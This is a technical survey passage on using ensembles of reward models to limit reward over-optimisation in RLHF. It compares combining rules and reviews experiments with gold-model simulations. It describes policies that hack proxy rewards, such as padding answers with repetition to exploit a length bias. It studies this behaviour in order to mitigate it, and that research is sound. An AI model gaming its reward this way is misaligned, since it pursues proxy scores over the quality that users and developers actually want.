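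Suppose that A's true quality is 2.04, and that B's is either 0.2, the dissenter's score, or 3.45, the average of the other four scores. B has the higher expected quality if the chance that the dissenter is right is below 43 per cent. Using the mean is equivalent to assuming that this chance is 20 per cent, since the dissenter is one of five members, and using the minimum is equivalent to assuming that it is 100 per cent.

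A low score from only one ensemble member probably becomes more likely to be right as optimisation proceeds. On ordinary text such a score is often noise, but training moves the policy towards responses that most members overrate. That would favour a more conservative rule under heavy optimisation, though experimental results differ on how much the choice matters. Coste and colleagues saw clear gains from the conservative rules, while Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences.

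### Scores without a common zero

The example relied on the members' scores being comparable, but the Bradley-Terry loss is unchanged if all of a member's scores for a prompt shift by the same constant. Such shifts never change which response has the highest mean score, but they can change the choice under every other rule.

Adding 3.2 to both of the fifth member's scores leaves its score for A two points above its score for B. But A's scores are now 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.4, and B's are 3.5, 3.4, 3.6, 3.3 and 3.4. The minimum now selects B instead of A. The two penalties that had selected A also switch to B, because A's scores now vary much more than B's. The mean still selects B, by 0.76.

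A different shift makes the median go wrong. If the first two members' original scores are lowered by four points each and the third and fourth members' are raised by four, the fifth member's score is in the middle for both responses, so the medians are 2.2 for A and 0.2 for B. The median therefore picks A even though four of the five members prefer B, and the rule was supposed to follow the majority.

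If one member's constant for a prompt is far enough below the others', that member gives the lowest score to every response. Taking the minimum is then the same as using that single reward model, selected by accident.

Afrin and Shihab note that rescaling each reward model's scores over the whole dataset is not enough, because a single shift per model does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

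The extra loss term of Eisenstein and colleagues fixes the constant during training instead. With it, the loss on each pair is

−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) + η·(r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))²

with η = 0.01. (Their paper prints a plus sign before the extra term in an objective to be maximised, which would push the sums away from zero. It only makes sense as a penalty.) The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores and the second only on their sum, so training can centre a pair without changing the gap. Suppose the shifted scores of 5.4 and 3.4 came from a training pair in which people preferred A. The preference loss would be 0.13 and the penalty 0.77. Moving the scores to +1 and −1 leaves the preference loss where it was and removes the penalty.

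*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses the same term and calls the step crucial but often overlooked. Without it, a large standard deviation may reflect only arbitrary constants.

The remedy is limited, however, because it sets the zero by the responses in the training data. The members' disagreement about a response therefore becomes disagreement about how it compares with those responses. If A and B were the only training pair for their prompt, and training centred them perfectly, each member's two scores would be equal and opposite. The variances of A and B would then be identical, so no value of λ could overturn the mean's preference for B. A new prompt has no training pair to centre, so the remedy depends on the centring generalising. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary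 is factually consistent with its source, avoid the problem because their labels fix the zero.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, subtracting a baseline for each prompt. The ensemble members are policies rather than reward models. Each trains on its own share of the comparisons with a variant of direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Such a policy implies a reward, β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], but again only up to a constant for each prompt. Before taking the minimum, the method subtracts from each member's implied reward its average over the responses to that prompt in the other members' data. This removes the constant, as long as the other members' data include the same prompt.

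### One formula behind three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives three of the rules above from a single formula. It is a theory preprint from June and contains no experiments.

Imagine an adversary who wants a response's average score to be as low as possible and may change how much each member counts. Member j starts with weight 1/J and ends with weight w_j. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones, and so minimises

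Σ w_j·r_j + β·Σ w_j·log(J·w_j)

subject to the weights adding up to one. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one member to another must make no difference, so r_j + β·log(J·w_j) is the same for every member. That gives

w_j = e^(−r_j/β) / Σ_k e^(−r_k/β)

and low-scoring members get more weight. Now write C for the average of e^(−r/β) over the members. Then log(J·w_j) equals −r_j/β − log C, and when this goes back into the adversary's objective the score terms cancel. What remains is the effective reward:

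r̃ = −β·log E[e^(−r/β)]

For an ensemble, E is the average over its members. Hahami and colleagues derive the formula for any probability distribution over the reward, including a set of J equally likely scores.

If β is very large, the penalty stops the adversary from changing the weights, and the formula gives the mean. If β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. For values in between, the effective reward is at least the lowest score and at most β·log J above it.

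The variance penalty appears when the reward has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s². In that case E[e^(−r/β)] equals e^(−μ/β + s²/(2β²)), and so

r̃ = μ − s²/(2β)

which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions this is only the beginning of a series, and the next term, κ₃/(6β²), depends on the skew through the third central moment κ₃. (The median and the mean minus the standard deviation don't come out of the formula.)

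The derivation uses β, the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, for the adversary's budget as well, which fixes λ at 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues say they tie the two coefficients for simplicity. The budget could also be a multiple cβ, giving λ = 1/(2cβ), so the theory suggests a default for λ, but β and λ still have to be tuned together in training.

The same preprint has a second derivation, in which uncertainty raises the reward. It treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal. Averaging over the uncertainty then gives β·log E[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward. The pessimism of the first derivation therefore comes entirely from assuming an adversary, not from uncertainty itself. That assumption about the optimiser seems reasonable here, because the policy searches for responses that the ensemble members overrate.

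### Where the normal approximation fails

Response B's scores, four high and one very low, look nothing like a sample from a normal distribution. The table compares the exact formula with the version that assumes normally distributed scores, at three values of β. The first two values of β correspond to the values of λ used earlier.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | A, exact | A, normal | B, exact | B, normal | Fifth member's weight for B |
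|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 2.63 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 1.66 | 1.95 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 0.36 | −5.7 | 100% |

The two versions agree almost perfectly for A, but for B they agree only when β is large. At β = 1 the normal version scores B too high, because a symmetric curve understates how far the one low score lies from the rest.

At β = 0.1 the normal version is far too harsh. The exact value is 0.36, which is the lowest score plus 0.1·log 5, but the normal version gives −5.7 (or −7.8 with the J−1 divisor that Hahami and colleagues use). The adversary could never reach a value that low, because no weighting of the five scores can average less than 0.2. Under the normal version, a response that all five members score at 0.2 would earn far more than B, although four of them prefer B by more than three points and the fifth is indifferent.

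For response B, this problem begins when β is below about 0.33, or λ is above 1.5. The exact formula avoids it at any β, because raising a member's score by a small amount raises the effective reward by that amount times the member's weight, which is always positive.

Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this breakdown, giving the example of an ensemble of ten in which two members score a response low and the other eight score it high. They still recommend the normal version as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about a distribution's skew or tails. The exact formula also has sampling problems. When β is small, the result depends almost entirely on one low score, and a finite ensemble gives too high a value on average because it may not include a score as low as the distribution allows. For heavy-tailed distributions, they suggest averaging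 over only the lowest part of the distribution. With five members, that could mean averaging the two lowest scores, which gives 1.95 for A and 1.75 for B.

But five members do not estimate even a variance well. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the relative error of the estimated variance is

√(2/(J−1))

or about 71 per cent for five members. Ten members bring it down to 47 per cent, and an error of 10 per cent would take 201. Suppose the true variance for a response like B is 1.7. At λ = 0.5 the penalty should then be 0.85, but the estimate of it has a typical error of 0.6, nearly as large as the 0.76 by which the mean prefers B to A. Selection makes this worse. Among many candidate responses, the one with the highest penalised reward will tend to be one whose members happen to agree more than they should, so the winner's curse applies to the estimated disagreement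 as well as to the scores.

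## Tests against a simulated true reward

The importance of the combining rule depends on the kinds of errors real reward models make. Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against over-optimisation in language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model in place of human judges. Ensembles beat single reward models in almost all their results, and under PPO the conservative rules did clearly better than the mean, but later experiments have been less favourable.

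### The set-up

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The proxy reward models also came from Pythia and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. For the gold model, Coste and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human preferences. AlpacaFarm is a simulation framework for RLHF research.

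After supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, the policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. Coste and colleagues ran the experiment with clean labels and again with 25 per cent of the labels flipped, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. The trained proxies predicted between 60 and 75 per cent of held-out labels correctly.

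Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. They differed only in random seed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. For the single-model baseline, Coste and colleagues optimised against each member separately and averaged the results. This baseline is fair because a developer could not have identified the most robust member beforehand. In one set of five, for example, the model with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did.

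For best-of-n, the policy wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Drawing fresh samples for every smaller n would have been wasteful, so the same answers served for the whole curve. Sort a prompt's N answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The answer in position i wins a random draw of n answers if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it, which has probability

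C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score at n without any further sampling. At n = 12,500 all the weight is on the top answer, so the end of each curve depends on just one answer per prompt.

### Best-of-n

With 44-million-parameter reward models, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty (λ = 0.5) ended with higher gold scores than the single models. The gains were up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones, though the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 70 per cent. As n increased, the gold score never fell under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it fell under the mean when the labels were noisy.

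The 75 per cent figure probably overstates what an ensemble adds. It compares scores at n = 12,500, by which point single models trained on noisy labels had over-optimised and lost some of their earlier gains. A developer who stopped a single model at its best n would have gained less by switching to an ensemble, although finding that n requires an independent measure of quality. A percentage gain in reward also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which the Bradley-Terry model does not fix.

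Win rates do not depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale. Coste and colleagues compared the final answers from each method and counted how often the gold model scored the ensemble's answer above a single model's, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The table gives their results with noisy labels.

| Reward-model size | Optimiser | Mean | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
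| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The standard deviation across the five single models was about one percentage point for best-of-n and three to four points for PPO.

In best-of-n, most of the improvement came from using five models rather than one. Penalising the variance added 0.4 to 3.6 points to the mean's result. With the 44-million-parameter models, the mean over-optimised but still won nearly as often as the conservative rules, so its decline cannot have been large by n = 12,500. In that setting, the minimum won 58.3 per cent of the time, a rate indistinguishable from that of the variance penalty.

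Coste and colleagues conclude that conservative optimisation "practically eliminates" over-optimisation in best-of-n. But their curves stop at 8.4 nats (12,500 samples), and under Gao and colleagues' formula, a modest gain in robustness can move the peak well past that. The clean-label version is a particularly weak test, because Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing over-optimisation within their range of n unless they added noise. The experiment shows that the conservative rules delayed the decline beyond that range, but not whether they removed it.

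### PPO

PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point, with KL divergences of up to about 150 nats in most runs, although the two scales are not directly comparable. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation and ended with higher gold scores than the mean or the single models, but the gold score still fell. Adding a small KL penalty stopped the decline with little loss of gold reward.

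The choice of rule mattered more under PPO than in best-of-n. With the smallest reward models, the mean won 50.8 per cent of comparisons, no better than a single model, while the minimum won 57.9 per cent and the variance penalty 59.0 per cent. With the largest, the variance penalty was about seven points ahead of the mean. This fits the argument that PPO can train a policy to exploit whichever member overrates its answers, while best-of-n can only choose among answers the reference policy already produces.

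Coste and colleagues also extended some runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a small KL penalty. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best, and the paper concludes that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. That conclusion may be too strong for these runs, because a KL penalty eventually offsets the reward gained by moving the policy further. Additional steps may then barely change the policy, so 10,000 steps need not mean three times the optimisation pressure.

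When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named the right airport and then repeated, with small variations, that the airport was a major hub, until the answer reached the length limit. Coste and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of content. The ensemble-trained policies gave more varied answers to the same question.

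### Size, data and λ

The ensembles outperformed single models at all three reward-model sizes and, with the 44-million-parameter models, at every training-set size that Coste and colleagues tried. They describe these gains as orthogonal to those from scaling, so a developer can have both. The highest win rates in the table are for the largest reward models, which were about as big as the policy, so ensembles do more than compensate for weak reward models. Training against these largest models took 6,000 PPO steps instead of 3,000 because the policy changed more slowly, and the ensembles' advantage only became clear in the later steps.

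These comparisons hold the size of each member fixed, so the ensemble always has five times as many parameters as the single model it beats. Coste and colleagues defend this by arguing that a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained language model, which is expensive if nobody has trained one, whereas extra members only need more fine-tuning. The argument is weaker for a developer who already has larger pretrained models.

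Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and ensembles of five did about as well as those of four. The variance formula predicts diminishing returns, but not such a sudden stop, since by that formula the fifth member should help a little over half as much as the fourth. The point where the gains levelled off may therefore depend partly on which models happened to be in each ensemble.

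The variance penalty worked well with most reasonable values of its weight, λ, in both best-of-n and PPO, and Coste and colleagues suggest that a developer may not need to tune it. This is reassuring because five scores give a poor estimate of variance. But every reward model in these experiments came from the same family and was trained on the same kind of data, so a value of λ that worked here may not suit reward models whose scores have a different range.

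### Disagreement during training

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the ensemble members' scores as PPO changed the policy. The variance started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. With noisy labels, it grew by about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but by only about 20 per cent when the policy trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. With clean labels, it almost tripled under the mean and rose only slightly under the penalty.

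They take this as a sign that a policy trained on the mean exploits members that overrate its responses, and that the penalty prevents this. The growth in disagreement under the mean fits that explanation. The small growth under the penalty is weaker evidence, because the policy was rewarded for responses on which the members agree and would have found such responses whether or not the scores were correct. Disagreement would also grow little if the policy moved towards errors shared by all five members. The gold scores are better evidence that the penalty helped.

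### What the simulation leaves out

A simulation of this kind can evaluate far more answers than people could. The gold model scored 12.5 million for the best-of-n curves alone. Because it also supplied the labels, its scores are by definition the true reward, and any gap between proxy and gold reward must come from the proxy. However, the simulation cannot detect the gold model's mistakes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged of their own experiment.

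The answers about Seattle illustrate the risk. Coste and colleagues rate the conservative rules' answers as strong, but the policy trained with the variance penalty put Seattle-Tacoma airport 70 miles east of the city, and the one trained on the minimum put it 43 miles away. The airport is about 14 miles south. The policy trained on a single reward model gave a repetitive answer, but its figure of 10 miles was closer than either. One prompt proves very little, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy will often get such facts wrong. But if the gold model cannot detect a wrong distance, its scores will not reflect the error.

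Random label noise is also kinder to a reward model than human bias. Suppose that clean labels would favour the first answer with probability p. After a quarter of the labels have been flipped at random, the probability is

0.25 + 0.5p

which is above one half exactly when p is. Random flips weaken the signal but never reverse it, so a reward model with enough data could still learn the right ranking. If annotators instead tend to choose the more confident answer whether or not it is correct, more data only teaches the bias more precisely, and every member learns it.

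With limited data, each reward model fits some of the flipped labels. If members with different seeds fit them differently, they share only part of the resulting error, and an ensemble can reduce the rest. This may be why the gains were so much larger with noisy labels. The advantage persisted when Coste and colleagues raised the noise to 35 per cent, but they did not test labels that were wrong in a consistent direction.

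The members were also about as similar as separately trained reward models can be. More varied members might share fewer errors, so the results could underestimate the benefit of ensembles. All the models were small by today's standards, and Coste and colleagues call for replication on other datasets and with larger models. They also left open whether ensembles would help if the developer kept collecting new labels during training.

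### Retraining the reward model in rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the use of new labels by repeating the whole cycle four times. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled them, a new reward model was trained on the labels, and PPO optimised the policy for 6,000 steps. The study used the same gold model as before, a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, and reward models built from 70- and 160-million-parameter Pythia models. Most results are averages over eight random seeds. The KL penalty was tiny (β = 0.0001), so it did little to constrain the policy.

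By the fourth round a developer has four reward models, each from a different stage of training. Wolf and colleagues compared four ways to use them: keep only the latest, take the mean of their scores, take the minimum, or average their parameters into a single model. These models were trained on answers from different policies, so they should differ more than the members of the ensemble above, which vary only in their seed. However, the older ones were never trained on answers like the current policy's.

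With the smaller reward models, the mean brought no significant improvement over the latest model alone. Parameter averaging did about as well, differing somewhat only at intermediate KL divergences. All of these methods improved greatly on the first round, in which the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, but that improvement came from the new labels, not from combining reward models. The best method trained a single reward model on the comparisons from all rounds, and its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

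A likely reason is that the mean weights the oldest and newest reward models equally, although only the newest was trained on the current policy's answers. Pooling the data lets one model learn from every round without carrying over an earlier model's mistakes on text it had not seen. However, training the reward model on pooled data takes longer with every round, whereas an ensemble needs every member to score every response during PPO.

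Increasing the reward models from 70 to 160 million parameters improved the results of the mean and the minimum more than those of any other method, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of pooling the data. Wolf and colleagues take this to mean that combining reward models helps once the models are expressive enough. Two sizes, both small, are too few to establish a trend, but the finding agrees with the high win rates of the largest ensembles in the earlier experiment.

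The gains levelled off after about three rounds for most methods, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, each rescaled to mean zero and variance one. This can reveal mismatches among the highest-scoring responses that an average hides. The distributions grew closer early in each round, then moved apart again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. Retraining therefore reduced the proxy's errors, but further optimisation still led the policy to new ones.

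Policies that restarted each round from the supervised fine-tuned model were the most robust. Those that continued from the previous round's policy were hard to correct once they had over-optimised, even with a better reward model. An ensemble that prevents over-optimisation in the first round might therefore be more useful than one introduced in the fourth. These experiments did not test that, because the first round had only one reward model.

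### Ensembles as a baseline for other methods

Two papers from 2025 include ensembles as baselines in tests of new methods. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so these results are better evidence of how ensembles compare with other baselines than of how they compare with the new methods.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama3-8B, a much larger policy than those above. It measured the "energy" of a layer's internal state by adding up the absolute values of its components. The energy lost between the input and output of the final layer rose during PPO, and rose most for responses that showed signs of reward hacking. The paper's method, EPPO, subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to how far this loss has moved from its value before training.

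GPT-4 compared EPPO's responses with each rival's, judging every pair in both orders. The table shows the share of comparisons the rival won, counting a tie as half a win, so 50 per cent would mean that the rival had matched EPPO. The first two test sets contain requests for help and potentially harmful requests, the third contains general instructions, and the fourth contains Reddit posts to summarise.

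| Rival to EPPO | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 15.5% | 16% | 22% | 23.5% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 26% | 37.5% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.5% | 22.5% | 29.5% | 34% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 33.5% | 25% | 39% | 31% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 25.5% | 24% | 36% | 42% |
| Weight averaging | 27.5% | 29% | 33% | 40% |

All three ensembles did better against EPPO than plain PPO did on all four test sets. This supports, at a scale closer to practical use, the claim that several reward models are better than one. The results against a KL penalty were mixed. The minimum did better than the KL penalty on helpfulness and general instructions, and the variance penalty did much better on summaries, but every ensemble did far worse on harmlessness. A single reward model with a well-chosen KL penalty can therefore compete with an ensemble.

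No combining rule was consistently best. Taking the minimum scored highest among the ensemble methods on three test sets but lowest on summaries, where the variance penalty scored 11 points higher. These indirect comparisons need some caution, because two methods that do equally well against EPPO may not do equally well against each other. GPT-4's preferences are also a proxy for human preferences, although they are independent of the reward models' training.

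Miao and colleagues also used InfoRM, an earlier method that marks hacked responses as outliers in a reward model's internal representation. The ensembles and weight averaging produced noticeably fewer outliers than a standard reward model, but some remained.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reused the gold-model design with larger proxies. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons to train proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B. The baselines included four-member ensembles that took the minimum reward or applied the variance penalty.

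The paper's own method tries to detect unfamiliar text directly. The reward model still predicts the next token, and it learns how likely each token is in its comparison data. If the policy produces a token that is too unlikely in those data, training assigns that token the lowest possible value. Familiar tokens keep their ordinary value, whereas an ensemble penalty lowers the score of any response on which the members disagree, including good ones.

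To check directly where proxies fail, Dai and colleagues paired responses generated during training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts, and tested whether the proxy ranked them in the same order as the gold model. The rankings matched 75.9 per cent of the time when the responses contained only supported tokens, about as often as on ordinary test data. When the responses contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1 per cent, not far above chance, and such responses became more common as training went on.

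In these runs, most baselines, including the ensembles, over-optimised, while the new method's gold reward kept rising at all three proxy sizes. The ensembles' result agrees with the earlier finding that conservative rules alone reduce over-optimisation under PPO but do not eliminate it. Dai and colleagues attribute the ensembles' over-optimisation to members overrating the same unfamiliar responses. This is plausible, but their accuracy figures describe one proxy at a time. The figures show that a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, but not how often several members make the same mistake there.

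## Where the members' differences come from

The five reward models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons, which limited how much their mistakes could differ. A developer can make members differ more by varying an earlier stage of training or the training data between members.

| What varies | What the members still share |
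|---|---|
| Order of the data | Pretrained model, comparisons |
| Initial reward head (the layer that outputs the score) | Pretrained model, comparisons |
| Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate | Pretrained model, comparisons |
| Bootstrap sample (a random resample of the comparisons) | Pretrained model, annotators, part of the comparisons |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, source of the pretraining text, comparisons |
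| Model family | Comparisons, probably much of the pretraining text |
| Preference data | Pretrained model, unless that varies too |

The first four differences are shallow. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons, but its representation of language comes from pretraining on far more text. Members built on the same pretrained model start with the same features, and reward training mostly adjusts how much each feature counts. *Hyperparameters* probably produce differences as shallow as those from seeds, since changing the learning rate does not change the starting point.

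The ensemble in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) is an extreme case, with ten reward heads on a single Gemma-2B model and 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Each member's score is a different weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers. If those numbers do not represent a difference between two responses, none of the ten scores can reflect it.

### Five pretrainings, five fine-tunings each

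To separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. Pretraining ended before one full pass through the corpus, so each copy was trained on different text from the same source. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

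Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of replies from a helpful assistant. In the third, factual summarisation of news, the reward models learned from labels indicating whether one text follows from another.

At the largest size, the 25 models' held-out accuracy was 71.4 ± 0.8 per cent on Reddit summaries, 69.2 ± 0.6 on assistant replies and 91.3 ± 0.5 on the factual labels, where the second figure is the standard deviation across models. But two of the largest models with different pretrainings picked the same summary out of 16 only 40 per cent of the time, and the same assistant reply 44 per cent of the time. With a shared pretraining, the figures were 57 and 55 per cent. (Chance would give 6 per cent.)

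The members' differences are an example of what machine-learning researchers call underspecification, in which a training procedure reliably produces models that do well on data like the training data but behave differently from one another on other data. Held-out accuracies alone would give a developer no reason to prefer any of the 25 models, yet each would reward a somewhat different policy. The models disagreed more as PPO went on, and they disagreed most under a weak KL penalty. Pairs with different pretraining runs agreed less than pairs that shared one.

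### How much each seed contributes

Eisenstein and colleagues' published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in scores comes from each stage. Suppose one member picks the best of n responses and a second member scores the winner. If the two members' scores are jointly normal with equal variances, the winner's lead over an average response under the second member's scores is, on average, its lead under the first member's scores multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores.

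When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 points above the average one. The lead was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. These leads imply correlations of 0.89 and 0.76 with the first model's scores. The same calculation for the best of 2 summaries gives 0.90 and 0.76, so the normal model fits well over this range.

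On these figures, 76 per cent of the variance in a member's scores is shared by all members, 13 per cent is shared only by members with the same pretraining, and 11 per cent is specific to one fine-tuning run. The table gives the same breakdown for both tasks with human comparisons, at the largest n tested (64 for summaries, 32 for replies). Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Task and reward-model size | Common to all | From pretraining | From fine-tuning |
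|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 80% | 15% | 6% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 74% | 19% | 8% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Replies, 220 million | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Replies, 770 million | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 81% | 8% | 11% |

The common part contains true quality along with every error that all the models share. The other columns are private error of the kind that averaging reduces, but which of them an ensemble reduces depends on how the developer built it. Write P for the variance from pretraining and F for the variance from fine-tuning. Averaging J members then leaves

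fine-tuning ensemble: P + F/J

pretraining ensemble: (P + F)/J

On summaries, averaging five of the largest models leaves variance between training runs equal to 15 per cent of the total score variance for a fine-tuning ensemble and 5 per cent for a pretraining ensemble. Adding more fine-tuning runs hardly helps, because averaging models that share a pretraining run does not reduce the variance due to pretraining (P), which is 13 per cent here. Averaging two models with separate pretraining runs would leave 12 per cent.

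Fine-tuning seeds contributed more to the differences between members as the models grew, and for the largest models on assistant replies they contributed more than pretraining seeds. If that trend continued, fine-tuning ensembles would be less disadvantaged at larger sizes, but three sizes of one architecture are weak evidence for a trend. The estimates also apply to responses sampled from the reference policy, and PPO moves the policy away from those responses.

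### Whether the ensembles picked better responses

Each ensemble had five members. The next table shows how often the best-of-n winner beat a response from the reference policy, according to a larger T5 reward model, when the ensembles used their members' mean score.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
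| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretraining ensembles ranked first in all six rows, and single models ranked last. Separate pretraining helped more on summaries than on replies at every size, which roughly matches the shares of variance above.

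The table can also be used to compare an ensemble with one larger reward model, which Coste and colleagues did not do. Five 770-million-parameter models have somewhat more parameters in total than one 3-billion-parameter model. As a pretraining ensemble, they did about as well as the larger model on summaries (85.0 against 85.3 per cent) and slightly better on replies (79.2 against 77.9 per cent). At the next size down, a single 770-million-parameter model was clearly better than five 220-million-parameter models on summaries (79.2 against 72.1 per cent) and about as good on replies. So an ensemble is not obviously a better use of parameters than a larger reward model, at least for best-of-n with models this small.

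The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less than whether the members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. For the largest pretraining ensemble on summaries, the mean won 90.0 per cent of the time, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5, the median 88.9 and the minimum 88.3. Even the minimum beat every fine-tuning ensemble of the same size. The conservative rules beat the mean only with the smallest models on summaries, by about one percentage point. Coste and colleagues found conservative rules more useful, but they searched through up to 12,500 responses and trained some reward models on noisy labels. The results here come from searches of at most 64 responses, which give the optimiser fewer chances to find an answer that one member badly overrates.

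Eisenstein and colleagues based their significance tests on the prompted PaLM 2 evaluator's judgements of the largest models. The evaluator had not been given the training comparisons. Single models did significantly worse than ensembles on both summaries and replies (p < 0.001). The pretraining ensemble did significantly better than the fine-tuning ensemble on summaries at n = 64 (p < 0.001), but the differences between ensembles on replies at n = 32 were not significant. There were only five pretrained models of each size, so every pretraining ensemble of a given size used the same five. A different set might have produced a larger or smaller gain.

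Under PPO, pretraining ensembles again did better than fine-tuning ensembles and single models. In some runs, the T5 evaluator's reward fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single models, quite often with fine-tuning ensembles, and with pretraining ensembles only at the smallest size. This result is less favourable than that of Coste and colleagues, who found that a small KL penalty was enough to stop the decline.

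On factual summarisation, ensembles did only slightly better than single models, and it made little difference whether their members came from the same pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model could score well in the same easy way, by rewarding very short summaries. Even separately pretrained members all rewarded several such hacks.

### Disagreement as a guide to labelling

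Shared pretraining was already a suspected cause of an earlier failure. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried to use disagreement between reward models to decide which comparisons people should label. Each member started from the same pretrained model but had its own randomly initialised reward head and its own resample of the data, in which each comparison was equally likely to count twice or be left out.

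In the main test, 417-million-parameter models were trained on up to 4,096 of the roughly 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. To select each comparison, the method drew 16 at random and chose the one on which the members' predictions varied most. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better.

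This could have happened because the disagreement was uninformative or because all the comparisons were about equally useful. To find out which, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used its predictions as the true labels for new ensembles. They could then check whether the members disagreed more on comparisons where the ensemble's error was larger. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13 per cent of the variation in error. Resampling the data raised the correlation slightly, but not significantly.

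The average prediction was nevertheless well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 per cent of the time. These probabilities include uncertainty caused by disagreement among people, which more labels do not remove. Choosing what to label requires an estimate of the uncertainty that more labels could reduce, and Gleave and Irving relied on the members' disagreement for this.

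Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. They argued that fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the model already knows, and that this also keeps the members alike. They proposed pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one. They did not test the explanation, because their experiments included no separately pretrained members. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that separately pretrained members differ more, but did not try using them to choose which examples to label.

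The members' similarity is also probably not the whole explanation. Disagreement does not reflect errors that all members share, so its correlation with total error would stay low wherever those errors are large, even in a diverse ensemble. Summarising Reddit posts is also a narrow task, as Gleave and Irving acknowledge, and random selection may be hard to beat on it.

### Members from different model families

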